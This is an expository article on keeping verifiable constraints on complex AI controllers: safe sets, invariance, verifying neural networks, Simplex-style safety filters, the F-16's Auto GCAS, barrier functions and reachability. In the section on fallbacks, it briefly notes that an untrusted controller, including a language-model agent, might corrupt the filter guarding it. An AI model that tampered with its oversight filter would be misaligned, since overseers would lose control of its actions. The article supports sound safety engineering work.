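# Keeping verifiable constraints on AI systems with complex behaviour: control-theoretic approaches

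## Controllers, constraints and what it means to verify them

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control all work this way. Its appeal for safety work is that it offers proofs. Given an equation for how an aircraft moves, an engineer can often show that the aircraft will keep some minimum distance from another for as long as both are flying, not merely that it did so in testing.

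Such proofs are easiest when the controller is a short formula, but many AI systems now in use are far more complex. A large neural network can fly a drone and a language model can operate a computer, but nobody can tell from the millions or billions of numbers inside either what it will do in every situation. The more kinds of behaviour a controller can represent, the more cases a proof about it has to cover. Researchers have tried to address this by checking each action before it takes effect, proving properties of the network directly, building the constraint into the network or its training, steering the internal state of a language model, and guarding the commands that a language-model agent sends to other software. They disagree about the drawbacks of such enforcement, whether its guarantees still hold when the model of the world is wrong, and which requirements it can enforce at all.

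### The feedback loop

The *plant* is the system under control, such as a car, an aircraft or a file system. The *controller* is whatever chooses the next action from what it observes, and it may be a formula, a neural network, a language model or a person. Sensors carry measurements from the plant to the controller, and actuators such as brakes or motors turn the controller's output into an effect on the plant. The plant and controller therefore influence each other, which engineers call a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook, uses "closed loop" for a system connected in this way and "open loop" for the same system with the connection broken. A heater with a thermostat is closed loop because warming the room switches the heater off, while a heater on a timer is open loop because it runs regardless of the room's temperature. An early feedback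 controller was the centrifugal governor, which was already used in mills when James Watt adapted it in 1788 to control the speed of a steam engine. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, it combined sensing, control and actuation in one mechanism.

The *state* is a set of variables sufficient to predict what the plant will do next, given the controller's action. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. If time advances in steps, a model of the plant takes the form

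xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),

where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance, which stands for wind, worn parts and whatever else the model leaves out. The input has limits, because brakes and motors do, and a control is *admissible* if it respects them. With a car or a drone all of this is fairly concrete. It is less so for AI systems in general: *Out of Control* (2025), which carries the vocabulary over to them, describes some of the states involved as high-dimensional and only partly observable.

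Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, usually describe the same loop as a *Markov decision process*. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The controller is called a *policy*, and training searches for one with a high expected sum of discounted rewards. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) match the two vocabularies in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. The equation above and the table of transition probabilities are equivalent descriptions, and control theorists minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward. None of the five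 parts marks a state as forbidden, so unless someone adds a constraint, a crash is only a state with a bad reward, which a good enough reward elsewhere can outweigh.

### A car approaching a wall

The state of a car driving straight at a wall is its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. Its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. The car must not hit the wall, so the rule is d ≥ 0. The states that break no rule at this moment form the *constraint set*.

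Most of the trouble in this subject starts from the fact that the constraint set is too big. A car braking as hard as it can from speed v needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2a). It can avoid the wall only if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

The states that satisfy this inequality form the *safe set*, the states from which some admissible control can keep the car within the constraint set forever. (A car that is standing still or backing away is safe at any distance.) At 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it still satisfies the constraint but can no longer avoid a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

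*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) derives the same boundary in units where the maximum braking is 1, and describes the states between the two sets as ones from which a collision is inevitable. An alarm that checks only whether d ≥ 0 would not go off in any of these states. The gap between the sets comes from the physics rather than the rule, so it changes with physical conditions. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop.

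### Invariance

We can prove that a guarantee holds for ever, without checking infinitely many moments, by finding a set that the system cannot leave. A set S is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every trajectory that is in S at some time t₀ stays in S at all later times. In discrete time, it is enough to check that one step from any state in S lands in S, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

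For the car, define the margin h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at exactly the same rate, so h does not change. A car that begins with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 until it stands still, and the safe set is forward invariant under full braking. Under a cruise control that holds 20 m/s it is not. There the stopping distance stays at 40 metres while d falls by 20 metres a second, so a car that starts 100 metres out leaves the safe set after three seconds. The set is the same in both cases and only the controller differs, which is why Hobbs and colleagues insist that safety in this sense belongs to the closed loop and has no meaning without a controller. (With more conditions on its rate of change, a function like h becomes a *barrier function*, one kind of *certificate*: something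 which, once checked, proves that a constraint holds.)

A set is *control invariant* if at least one admissible controller makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant subset of the constraint set is called the *viability kernel*, or the largest safe set. For the car, this is the set already found. From any state outside it, no admissible controller can keep the car within the constraints, because the brakes are not strong enough.

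Small safe sets are easy to find. The states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, because the car can stay in it by never moving. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, remark that customers tend to return a robot of this kind, and they recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Engineers want a set close to the largest one, which is hard to find. The car needed only one line of algebra because it has two state variables and a simple equation of motion. Hobbs and colleagues report that, for complex systems with many variables, methods that compute an invariant set explicitly do not generally scale and may produce sets much smaller than the largest.

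### Why expressive controllers are hard to verify

The braking argument dealt with a controller that does one thing. If a neural network chooses the pedal position instead, a proof must cover whatever the network outputs in every state of the set. The network is an *expressive controller*, meaning that it can represent very varied behaviour, and this multiplies the cases the proof must cover.

The arithmetic is simplest for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But different inputs switch different units, and a network can fit complicated behaviour because it joins many linear pieces together. A network with n units has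 up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. They also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Verification is usually easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver could ignore many of the units during its search, and it proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks, for example that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Tools have improved a great deal since then, helped by an annual competition. Even so, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls neural network verification an open problem.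 *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that certificates have become harder to provide as policies have become larger and more expressive. The survey also lists transformers, the architecture behind language models, among the unsolved cases.

Besides size, a second difficulty is that most mature tools check only a single decision, namely whether the network avoids a bad output for all inputs in some region. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and contrast it with multi-step verification, which follows the network and the plant together over time. In the car example, a tool might prove that the network always brakes fully within 10 metres of the wall, but a car that reaches the 10-metre mark at 20 m/s will still crash. Ruling out the crash requires a model of the car as well as the network, and the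 computation grows quickly with the length of time covered.

Recent work has narrowed the "gap between expressiveness and certifiability" described in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026). In under ten minutes of training, the paper's method produced a neural network controller for a simulated quadrotor drone with ten state variables, together with a proof of *contraction*, which roughly means that trajectories within a certain region draw closer to one another. Ten variables is a lot for an exact proof. The paper's definition of contraction does not require the drone to stay inside the region, so guaranteeing that it never leaves, a property called *invariance*, needs a further argument.

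### Verification and validation

Everything so far concerns *verification*, which means checking whether a system meets its stated requirement. *Validation* means checking whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. Hobbs and colleagues phrase the two questions as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?"

A controller that waits until the last possible moment, brakes with full force and stops with the bumper touching the wall satisfies d ≥ 0, but no passenger would want it. The requirement also leaves out a pedestrian standing between the car and the wall, and no proof about d and v will reveal that omission. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. Engineers can prove mathematically that the aircraft never do, but pilots and accident investigators must judge whether 30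 metres is the right distance.

The model needs validating too. Suppose an engineer verifies the car assuming a = 5 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 4. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 50 metres, so a car that starts braking 45 metres from the wall, which is safe according to the proof, hits it at about 6 m/s. The proof is valid, but only for a car whose brakes match the model. Hsu and colleagues accordingly reject the complaint that formal guarantees aim at "absolute safety". On their account, a guarantee is a claim that a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure under conditions that the designer has to spell out.

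### Three strengths of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues write a constraint as c ≤ 0, where c depends on the state, the input and the disturbance (for the car, c = −d), and grade guarantees by what they ensure about c.

The strongest guarantee is that the constraint is never violated, meaning c ≤ 0 at every step for every disturbance the model allows. Engineers usually get this by assuming a bound on the disturbance and planning for the worst case within it.

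The next kind of guarantee is that violations have at most a stated probability. Brunke and colleagues state this probability for each time step, whereas Hsu and colleagues give a version for the whole run, in which the chance of ever failing is at most δ. The difference matters a good deal over long runs. If a controller acts ten times a second and respects its constraint with probability 99.9% at each step, its chance of getting through 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, without a violation is about 37%, assuming failures are independent.

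The weakest of the three is a *limit on expected cost*, which requires the total of c over a run, averaged over many runs, to stay below some budget. Much of reinforcement learning uses this form. It allows a violation in any particular run, or in every run if the budget is loose, as long as the average stays below the budget.

A tight enough budget on the average cost also limits the probability of any violation, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the cost is the number of time steps that a robot spends in unsafe states. If that number averages at most δ per run, the probability of any violation during a run is also at most δ, because the chance that something happens at least once cannot exceed the average number of times it happens. (The bound loosens slightly if later steps count for less, as they do with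 a discount factor.) The converse does not hold. A robot that falls over in 1% of its runs, and then lies on the floor for 200 steps, has a violation probability of 0.01 but averages two unsafe steps per run. A designer who would accept the 1% must therefore either reject this robot or set a budget so loose that it no longer guarantees the 1%. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained their own humanoid robot and drone with a cumulative cost, because constraining the probability directly tended to stall the learning.

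How strong a guarantee should be depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues think a probabilistic guarantee is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can be allowed to bump into things if it does so rarely. They are warier of it for self-driving cars, because dangerous events are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them even if the car would fail every time one occurred. Civil aviation does accept a probabilistic standard, but a very strict one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the rules for commercial aircraft require designers to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't cover that many hours, so the evidence has to come largely from analysis.

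## Leaving the complex controller unverified and checking its actions

If the evidence for safety has to come mostly from analysis, and the controller is too complicated to analyse, an engineer can put a small component between the controller and the plant, let it overrule the controller, and prove things only about the small component. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". Hobbs and colleagues call it *runtime assurance*, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac call the component a *safety filter*.

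None of them requires a proof about the complex part, and for some complex parts no proof is possible. Sha's example is a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, and too much morphine can kill, so the infusion pump has to be safe whatever the patient does with the button.

### Sorting a list with an untrusted program

Sha explains the idea with a program that must sort lists correctly and should ideally be fast. Suppose programmers have two versions. One uses bubble sort, a simple, slow method that keeps swapping neighbouring items until none is out of order, and they have proved it correct. The other is much faster but too complicated to verify.

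Developers can still use a fast sorting program they haven't verified if they restrict what it can do. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When the program finishes, the component goes through the result once to check that the items are in order. A timer, set according to the program's expected speed, limits how long the system waits. If the result arrives in time and passes the check, it becomes the output. Otherwise, the system uses bubble sort instead.

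The ban on changing items matters as much as the check, because without it the fast program could pass the check by returning a list of a million zeros. Checking a million items takes just under a million comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort may take about 500 billion. The system always returns a correctly sorted list, whatever replaces the fast program, which Sha points out could even be a person. In the worst case, the user waits for the timer to run out and then for bubble sort to finish.

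### Judging where a command leads

Control is harder because there is often no simple check like confirming that the list is in order. Whether an autopilot is right to move a control surface by two degrees depends on the wind, the destination and what the autopilot does next. And once the aircraft has responded to a command, the command can't be discarded like a badly sorted list.

Sha proposes judging the resulting state instead of the command. A command is allowed if a simple, trusted controller could still rescue the system afterwards, even though nobody knows whether the command was a good one. The next state must therefore lie in the safe set, not merely in the constraint set.

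The car from before is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes need 40 metres to stop it. Every tenth of a second, a neural network outputs a command to hold the speed. At 45 metres from the wall, this command would bring the car to 43 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the command passes the check. At 43 metres it passes again. At 41 metres the same command would bring the car to 39 metres, which is too close, so the brakes come on instead and the car stops one metre short of the wall.

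Sha's name for this design is the *Simplex architecture*. It has a complex controller that proposes commands, a simple controller that always has a safe command ready, and a switching rule that chooses between them. Write p for the proposed command, b(x) for the simple controller's command in state x, and S for a safe set that is forward invariant under the simple controller. The rule is then

u = p if f(x, p, w) is in S for every disturbance w that the model allows, and u = b(x) otherwise.

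A *safety filter* is a component between the controller and the plant that passes safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. Simplex does this by switching to another controller, while some other filters slightly adjust the proposed command.

The choice of S determines how often the filter intervenes. If S is the largest safe set, the filter is *least restrictive*, meaning it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of that set. An engineer who wrongly believes that the brakes are half as strong as they really are gets a filter that is also safe but starts braking about 80 metres from the wall. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often work with handcrafted sets that are smaller than the largest one, and their filters intervene more than they need to.

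### Why the proof does not grow with the controller

A Simplex system that starts in S stays in S. The filter accepts a proposed command only if the next state will be in S. If it rejects the command, the simple controller acts, and the next state is in S because S is invariant under that controller. The same argument applies at every later step.

This argument covers every possible command at once, so it does not depend on where p came from. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it would not involve their 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. They describe the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory where outside users upload code that drives a swarm of small robots. Every upload is a new controller, and checking each one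 in advance would take the operators far too long, so a filter prevents collisions while the code runs.

The proof still needs S, which depends on the plant. Hess and colleagues object that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller, depending on how many state variables the plant has and how uncertain the model is. A filter is therefore most attractive when the plant is much easier to describe than its controller, as with a car driven by a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues themselves advise against a filter when a simple controller would do or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, since a filter adds cost, parts that can fail and places for an attacker to get in. They also say that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

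### The Boeing 777 and the F-16

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example and says its flight-control software contains two controllers. The normal controller, which Boeing developed for this aircraft, is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the states in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Sha trusts the 747 laws because they are simple, well understood and had been in use for over 25 years, which is weaker support than the proof behind his bubble sort.

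In the F-16 fighter, the unverified controller is the pilot. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses GPS and a digital terrain map to continually predict the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

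In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

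The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the most recent dated count of such rescues, 12 F-16s and three F-22s. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists the same number of F-16s, with 13 pilots. These counts omit any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't give a success rate. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010. The US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

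According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions, and this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a recovery counts as unnecessary, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it does not activate during landing, during refuelling in the air or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The designers accepted these gaps in protection so that pilots would leave the system on.

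### Doing without a verified fallback

Simplex needs a simple fallback controller that has been proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) notes that there is a standard way to construct one if the plant's equations and constraints are linear, but no direct way if they are not. In the paper's *black-box Simplex* architecture, neither controller has to be proved safe, and the fallback can even be wrong.

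At each step, the complex controller proposes a command, and the second controller, which may be another neural network, produces a plan that starts with that command and then brings the system to safety. For the car, the plan might be to hold the speed for a tenth of a second, then brake fully and keep the brakes on. A verified decision module simulates the plan before executing any of it. The module accepts the plan only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system breaks no constraint while following the plan or while repeating its last command forever afterwards. The module stores an accepted plan and executes its first command. If the plan is rejected or doesn't arrive, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

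Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe, whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The module then always has a permanently safe plan to follow. But a module that rejected every new plan would also keep the system safe, and the car would brake at once and never move again. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the complex controller always stays in charge. Each of its commands must leave some permanently safe plan available, the second controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every permanently safe plan.

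Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s steered by neural networks. When 15 aircraft crossed a circle towards one another under the networks alone, two of them collided. With the decision module in place, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic on a roundabout. The method needs an accurate model of the plant, because the module has to simulate the plans. They argue that conventional proofs about a fallback also need an accurate model.

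### What can go wrong with the fallback

A filter works only if the plant has a safe state to go to. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. These fallback states form only a small safe set, but the filter can accept any state from which the backup controller can reach one of them without breaking a constraint. Several simultaneous dangers are harder to handle. If separate filters guard against the ground and a no-fly zone, a system that avoids the ground first may enter the zone. An integrated filter can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

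The fallback also has to act in time. Sha lists this among the conditions that engineers must verify, and in the sorting example the timer ensures it. In black-box Simplex, a slow check doesn't compromise safety, because the decision module abandons it and follows the stored plan, which has already passed its own check. But the complex controller then loses control until a later check finishes in time, so it will rarely be in control if checks are usually slow.

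Finally, the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the filter. Sha runs the two sorting programs in separate virtual machines, and proposes building the trusted controller into hardware so that a fault in the operating system cannot affect it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest giving the untrusted controllers their own hardware. These measures work better for a controller that only outputs a steering command than for a language-model agent that can run commands on the same computer as its filter.

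False measurements can do as much damage as a corrupted program. If the navigation system failed and Auto GCAS did not notice, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore monitors its own inputs and does not act when a supporting system has failed. Such checks must themselves be correct, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Adding a second filter to check the first would not settle this, because the second would need checking too. The usual answer is to keep the switching rule and the backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify directly.

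### Safety standards

Aviation has long allowed less trusted software to send commands to more trusted software. Sha describes flight guidance systems that are too complex to be certified at the highest level but still steer an autopilot that is, even though the flight-control system as a whole must meet that level. The standards body ASTM International published the first standard for runtime assurance in 2017. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it covers unmanned aircraft and follows the Simplex design, while a second version from 2021 allows other kinds of filter. Complying with these industry standards is not the same as having a regulator's approval.

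Elsewhere, the relevant rules cover *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Hess and colleagues review several of them. IEC 61508, the general standard, recommends mathematical proof for systems with demanding safety requirements. Two documents from 2024 deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends monitoring an AI component and switching to a backup when necessary, and ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, requires logic that keeps the AI component within set limits.

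These standards require developers to show that risk is acceptably low. In Hess and colleagues' version, the rate of severe harm is the product of four factors: how often the system behaves hazardously, how likely this is to cause a critical event, how likely that event is to be uncontrollable, and how likely an uncontrolled event is to cause severe harm. A filter reduces the third factor. If it cuts the share of critical events that are uncontrollable from one in ten to one in a thousand, severe harm becomes a hundred times rarer, even if the controller behaves as badly as before. With a perfect model and perfect sensors, the third factor would be zero, but Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation.

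They find it unclear how much credit a developer can claim for a filter under these standards. Demonstrating a self-driving car's safety by testing alone could take hundreds of millions of miles. They expect filters to reduce this burden, but nobody has yet measured by how much. Developers would still have to specify the conditions in which the system may operate and identify the hazards it could meet there, because a filter enforces only the constraints it is given.

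## How a safety filter decides when to intervene

Once a designer has chosen the constraints, the filter needs a rule for which actions to pass. The Simplex rule works only once somebody has found the safe set. It also switches abruptly to the backup controller, so the car drives at full speed until it has to brake with full force.

Barrier functions make the intervention gradual. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set. Predictive filters avoid computing that set by planning an escape at every step, and shields replace the continuous state with a finite list of cases. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists barrier functions, reachability and predictive control among the recurring tools in ten years of papers from the learning-based control sessions at a major control conference.

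### Barrier functions

The car's margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Let u be its acceleration towards the wall, so that braking is a negative u and the brakes allow nothing below −a. While the car moves towards the wall, d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a).

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that, given some smoothness conditions, a set of the form h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0. This is hard to use in a filter because the condition applies only on the boundary, and a computer that checks ten times a second will usually miss the moment when the state crosses it. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict. The car would need u ≤ −a at every distance, so it would have to brake with full force even a kilometre from the wall.

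The modern condition lets the margin fall, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The designer chooses α, a positive number measured per second. (Any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.) If the inequality always holds, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. With α = 0.5, h can lose at most 39% of its value in a second. A function h is a barrier function if every state in the safe set has some admissible control that satisfies the inequality. The car's h qualifies because full braking makes dh/dt zero.

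*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that this condition is not very restrictive. If any controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set h ≥ 0, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of α, again assuming some smoothness.

### Finding the closest permitted action

Substituting the car's dh/dt into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ −a + aαh/v.

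The filter passes any request below this limit and replaces any request above it with the limit itself.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², and the neural network outputs a command to accelerate. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so h = 20. With α = 0.5, the limit is −5 + 5 × 0.5 × 20/20 = −2.5, and the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. With α = 1, the limit is zero and the car holds its speed. A least-restrictive filter would let it accelerate.

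Most plants have more than one control, so the filter has to choose among many permitted actions. It takes the one closest to the proposed action p:

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u admissible.

This is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. It takes this form when the control enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes dh/dt linear in u. This is the case for many vehicles and robots. Each further constraint adds another inequality. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) also includes performance goals in the program. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver's chosen speed is a goal that the program can miss at a penalty, while the following distance is a constraint that it must satisfy.

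### What caution costs

Both values of α keep the car safe, but the filter brakes earlier with the smaller one. If the controller keeps commanding a constant 20 m/s, the filter begins to brake 80 metres from the wall with α = 0.5 and 60 metres away with α = 1. A least-restrictive filter would start braking only at 40 metres.

Braking earlier makes the stop gentler and more comfortable, but slower. In a numerical solution of the equations, the deceleration peaks at about 3.7 m/s² with α = 0.5 and 4.7 m/s² with α = 1, compared with 5 m/s² for the last-moment stop. From 80 metres away, the car takes about 7.4 seconds to come within a metre of the wall with α = 0.5, and about 5.4 seconds if it brakes at the last moment. If the road is perfectly known, braking earlier doesn't make the stop any safer.

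In a digital filter, α has an upper limit. Between two checks, Δt apart, the margin h may fall by about αhΔt, and this must be less than h. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α to be less than 1/Δt, which is 10 per second for a filter that runs ten times a second. They ignore small changes in dh/dt between checks, so in practice engineers add some slack.

### Finding a valid barrier function

The quadratic program is easy to solve once someone has supplied h. For the car, h = d doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u. The brakes affect the distance only through the speed, so they cannot change this rate instantly.

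Ames and colleagues handle such cases with *exponential barrier functions*, which place a condition on the second derivative of h, or a higher one if necessary. They describe a simulation of DURUS, a two-legged robot, walking across stepping stones where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. The original constraint applies only when the foot lands, so the designers replaced it with one that applies throughout the step. The swinging foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, so that its path can end only on the stone.

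This method can still fail when actuators are limited. For the car, with h = d and both of the method's constants at 0.5 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.25d − v. At 41 metres and 20 m/s, the filter would have to brake at 9.75 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car a metre short of the wall. *Braking within Barriers* (2025), which covers vehicles with limited controls, describes finding a valid barrier function as hard for this reason. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the general search NP-hard.

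One practical method starts from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer defines h(x) as the smallest distance from the wall that the car would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For full braking this is d − v²/(2a), the margin used above. Ames and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, a function built in this way is always a valid barrier function, and it respects the actuator limits because the manoeuvre does. However, the safe set depends on the manoeuvre chosen. If the designer considered only braking, the set excludes states from which the car could avoid an obstacle only by swerving. *SafeSpace* (2026) therefore combines the safe sets of several backup controllers.

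For most plants, there is no simple formula for the worst moment of a manoeuvre, so the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre while it runs. It also has to calculate how the outcome would change if the current state were slightly different, because the quadratic program needs the gradient of h. These calculations become demanding as the number of state variables grows.

If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can instead search for a polynomial h before the system is switched on. It proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The inequalities multiply the unknown coefficients of h by other unknowns, which makes it hard to solve for all of them at once, so the computer usually fixes some, solves for the rest, and then swaps which ones are fixed. Ames and colleagues cite the use of this method for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

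### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game between a controller that acts to satisfy the constraint and a disturbance that acts to violate it. It doesn't start from a guess at h or a particular manoeuvre. Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed how to replace a yes-or-no outcome with a number, such as how close the car will come to the wall instead of whether it will hit it.

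Let g(x) be the margin in the present state, which for the car is just d. Let Vₙ(x) be the smallest margin that occurs over the next n steps if both sides play as well as they can. Then V₀(x) = g(x) and

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of Vₙ(f(x, u, w)) }.

For each possible action, the computation finds the worst disturbance w and the resulting margin. It picks the action whose worst case leaves the largest margin, then compares that margin with the present one, since later recovery can't undo a collision that has already happened. To cover the worst possible disturbance, the computation assumes that the disturbance can react to the control at each instant, though Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that real disturbances need not react at all.

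Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, with no disturbance and steps of one second. V₀ is the current distance, 30. V₁ is 12.5, the distance left after one second of full braking, which is the best the car can do. V₂ is 0, V₃ is −7.5 and V₄ is −10. The values become negative because the model lets the car continue past the wall until it stops. Further steps leave the value at −10, which means the car cannot avoid hitting the wall, even though it is still 30 metres away.

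Once the values stop changing everywhere, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. While the car is moving towards the wall, V is d − v²/(2a), the same function as before, but this time the recursion computes it, so nobody has to devise it by hand. The recursion also produces the best action in each state, and these actions together form a backup controller. With this set and this controller, the Simplex rule gives a least-restrictive filter.

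Computing V becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A computer usually stores V at the points of a grid, and with 100 points for each variable the car needs only 10,000 values. Six variables need 10¹² values, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Ten variables need 10²⁰, and a computer that updated a billion points per second would take over 3,000 years to complete one step of the recursion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six, and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers generally do these calculations in advance.

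Some larger problems can be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits a ten-variable model of a hovering quadrotor into subsystems and recombines the results exactly. Where no exact split exists, a designer can treat some variables as disturbances in the equations for others, which keeps the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. A neural network can also approximate V, as in the DeepReach method discussed in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), but the approximation then needs its own guarantee.

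Even with a perfect V, a filter that switches can produce *chatter*. Suppose the controller always asks for full acceleration. Near the boundary the filter brakes, and once the car has slowed, accelerating briefly becomes acceptable again. The filter passes the request, the car speeds up, and the filter brakes again. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out the actuators.

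### Keeping an escape plan

A *predictive filter* doesn't store the whole safe set. At each step it checks only whether the system could still reach safety after the proposed action. Black-box Simplex works in this way, with a second controller supplying the plans. *Model predictive shielding* simulates a fixed backup controller instead, and other filters search for the plan themselves by solving

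minimise ‖u₀ − p‖² over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1},

subject to the conditions that the predicted states stay in the constraint set and that the last one lies in a *terminal set*. This is a small safe set, such as the states in which the car is parked short of the wall. The filter carries out only u₀ and then solves the problem again from the new state. If the optimiser fails to find a new plan, the filter follows the rest of the old one, as in black-box Simplex.

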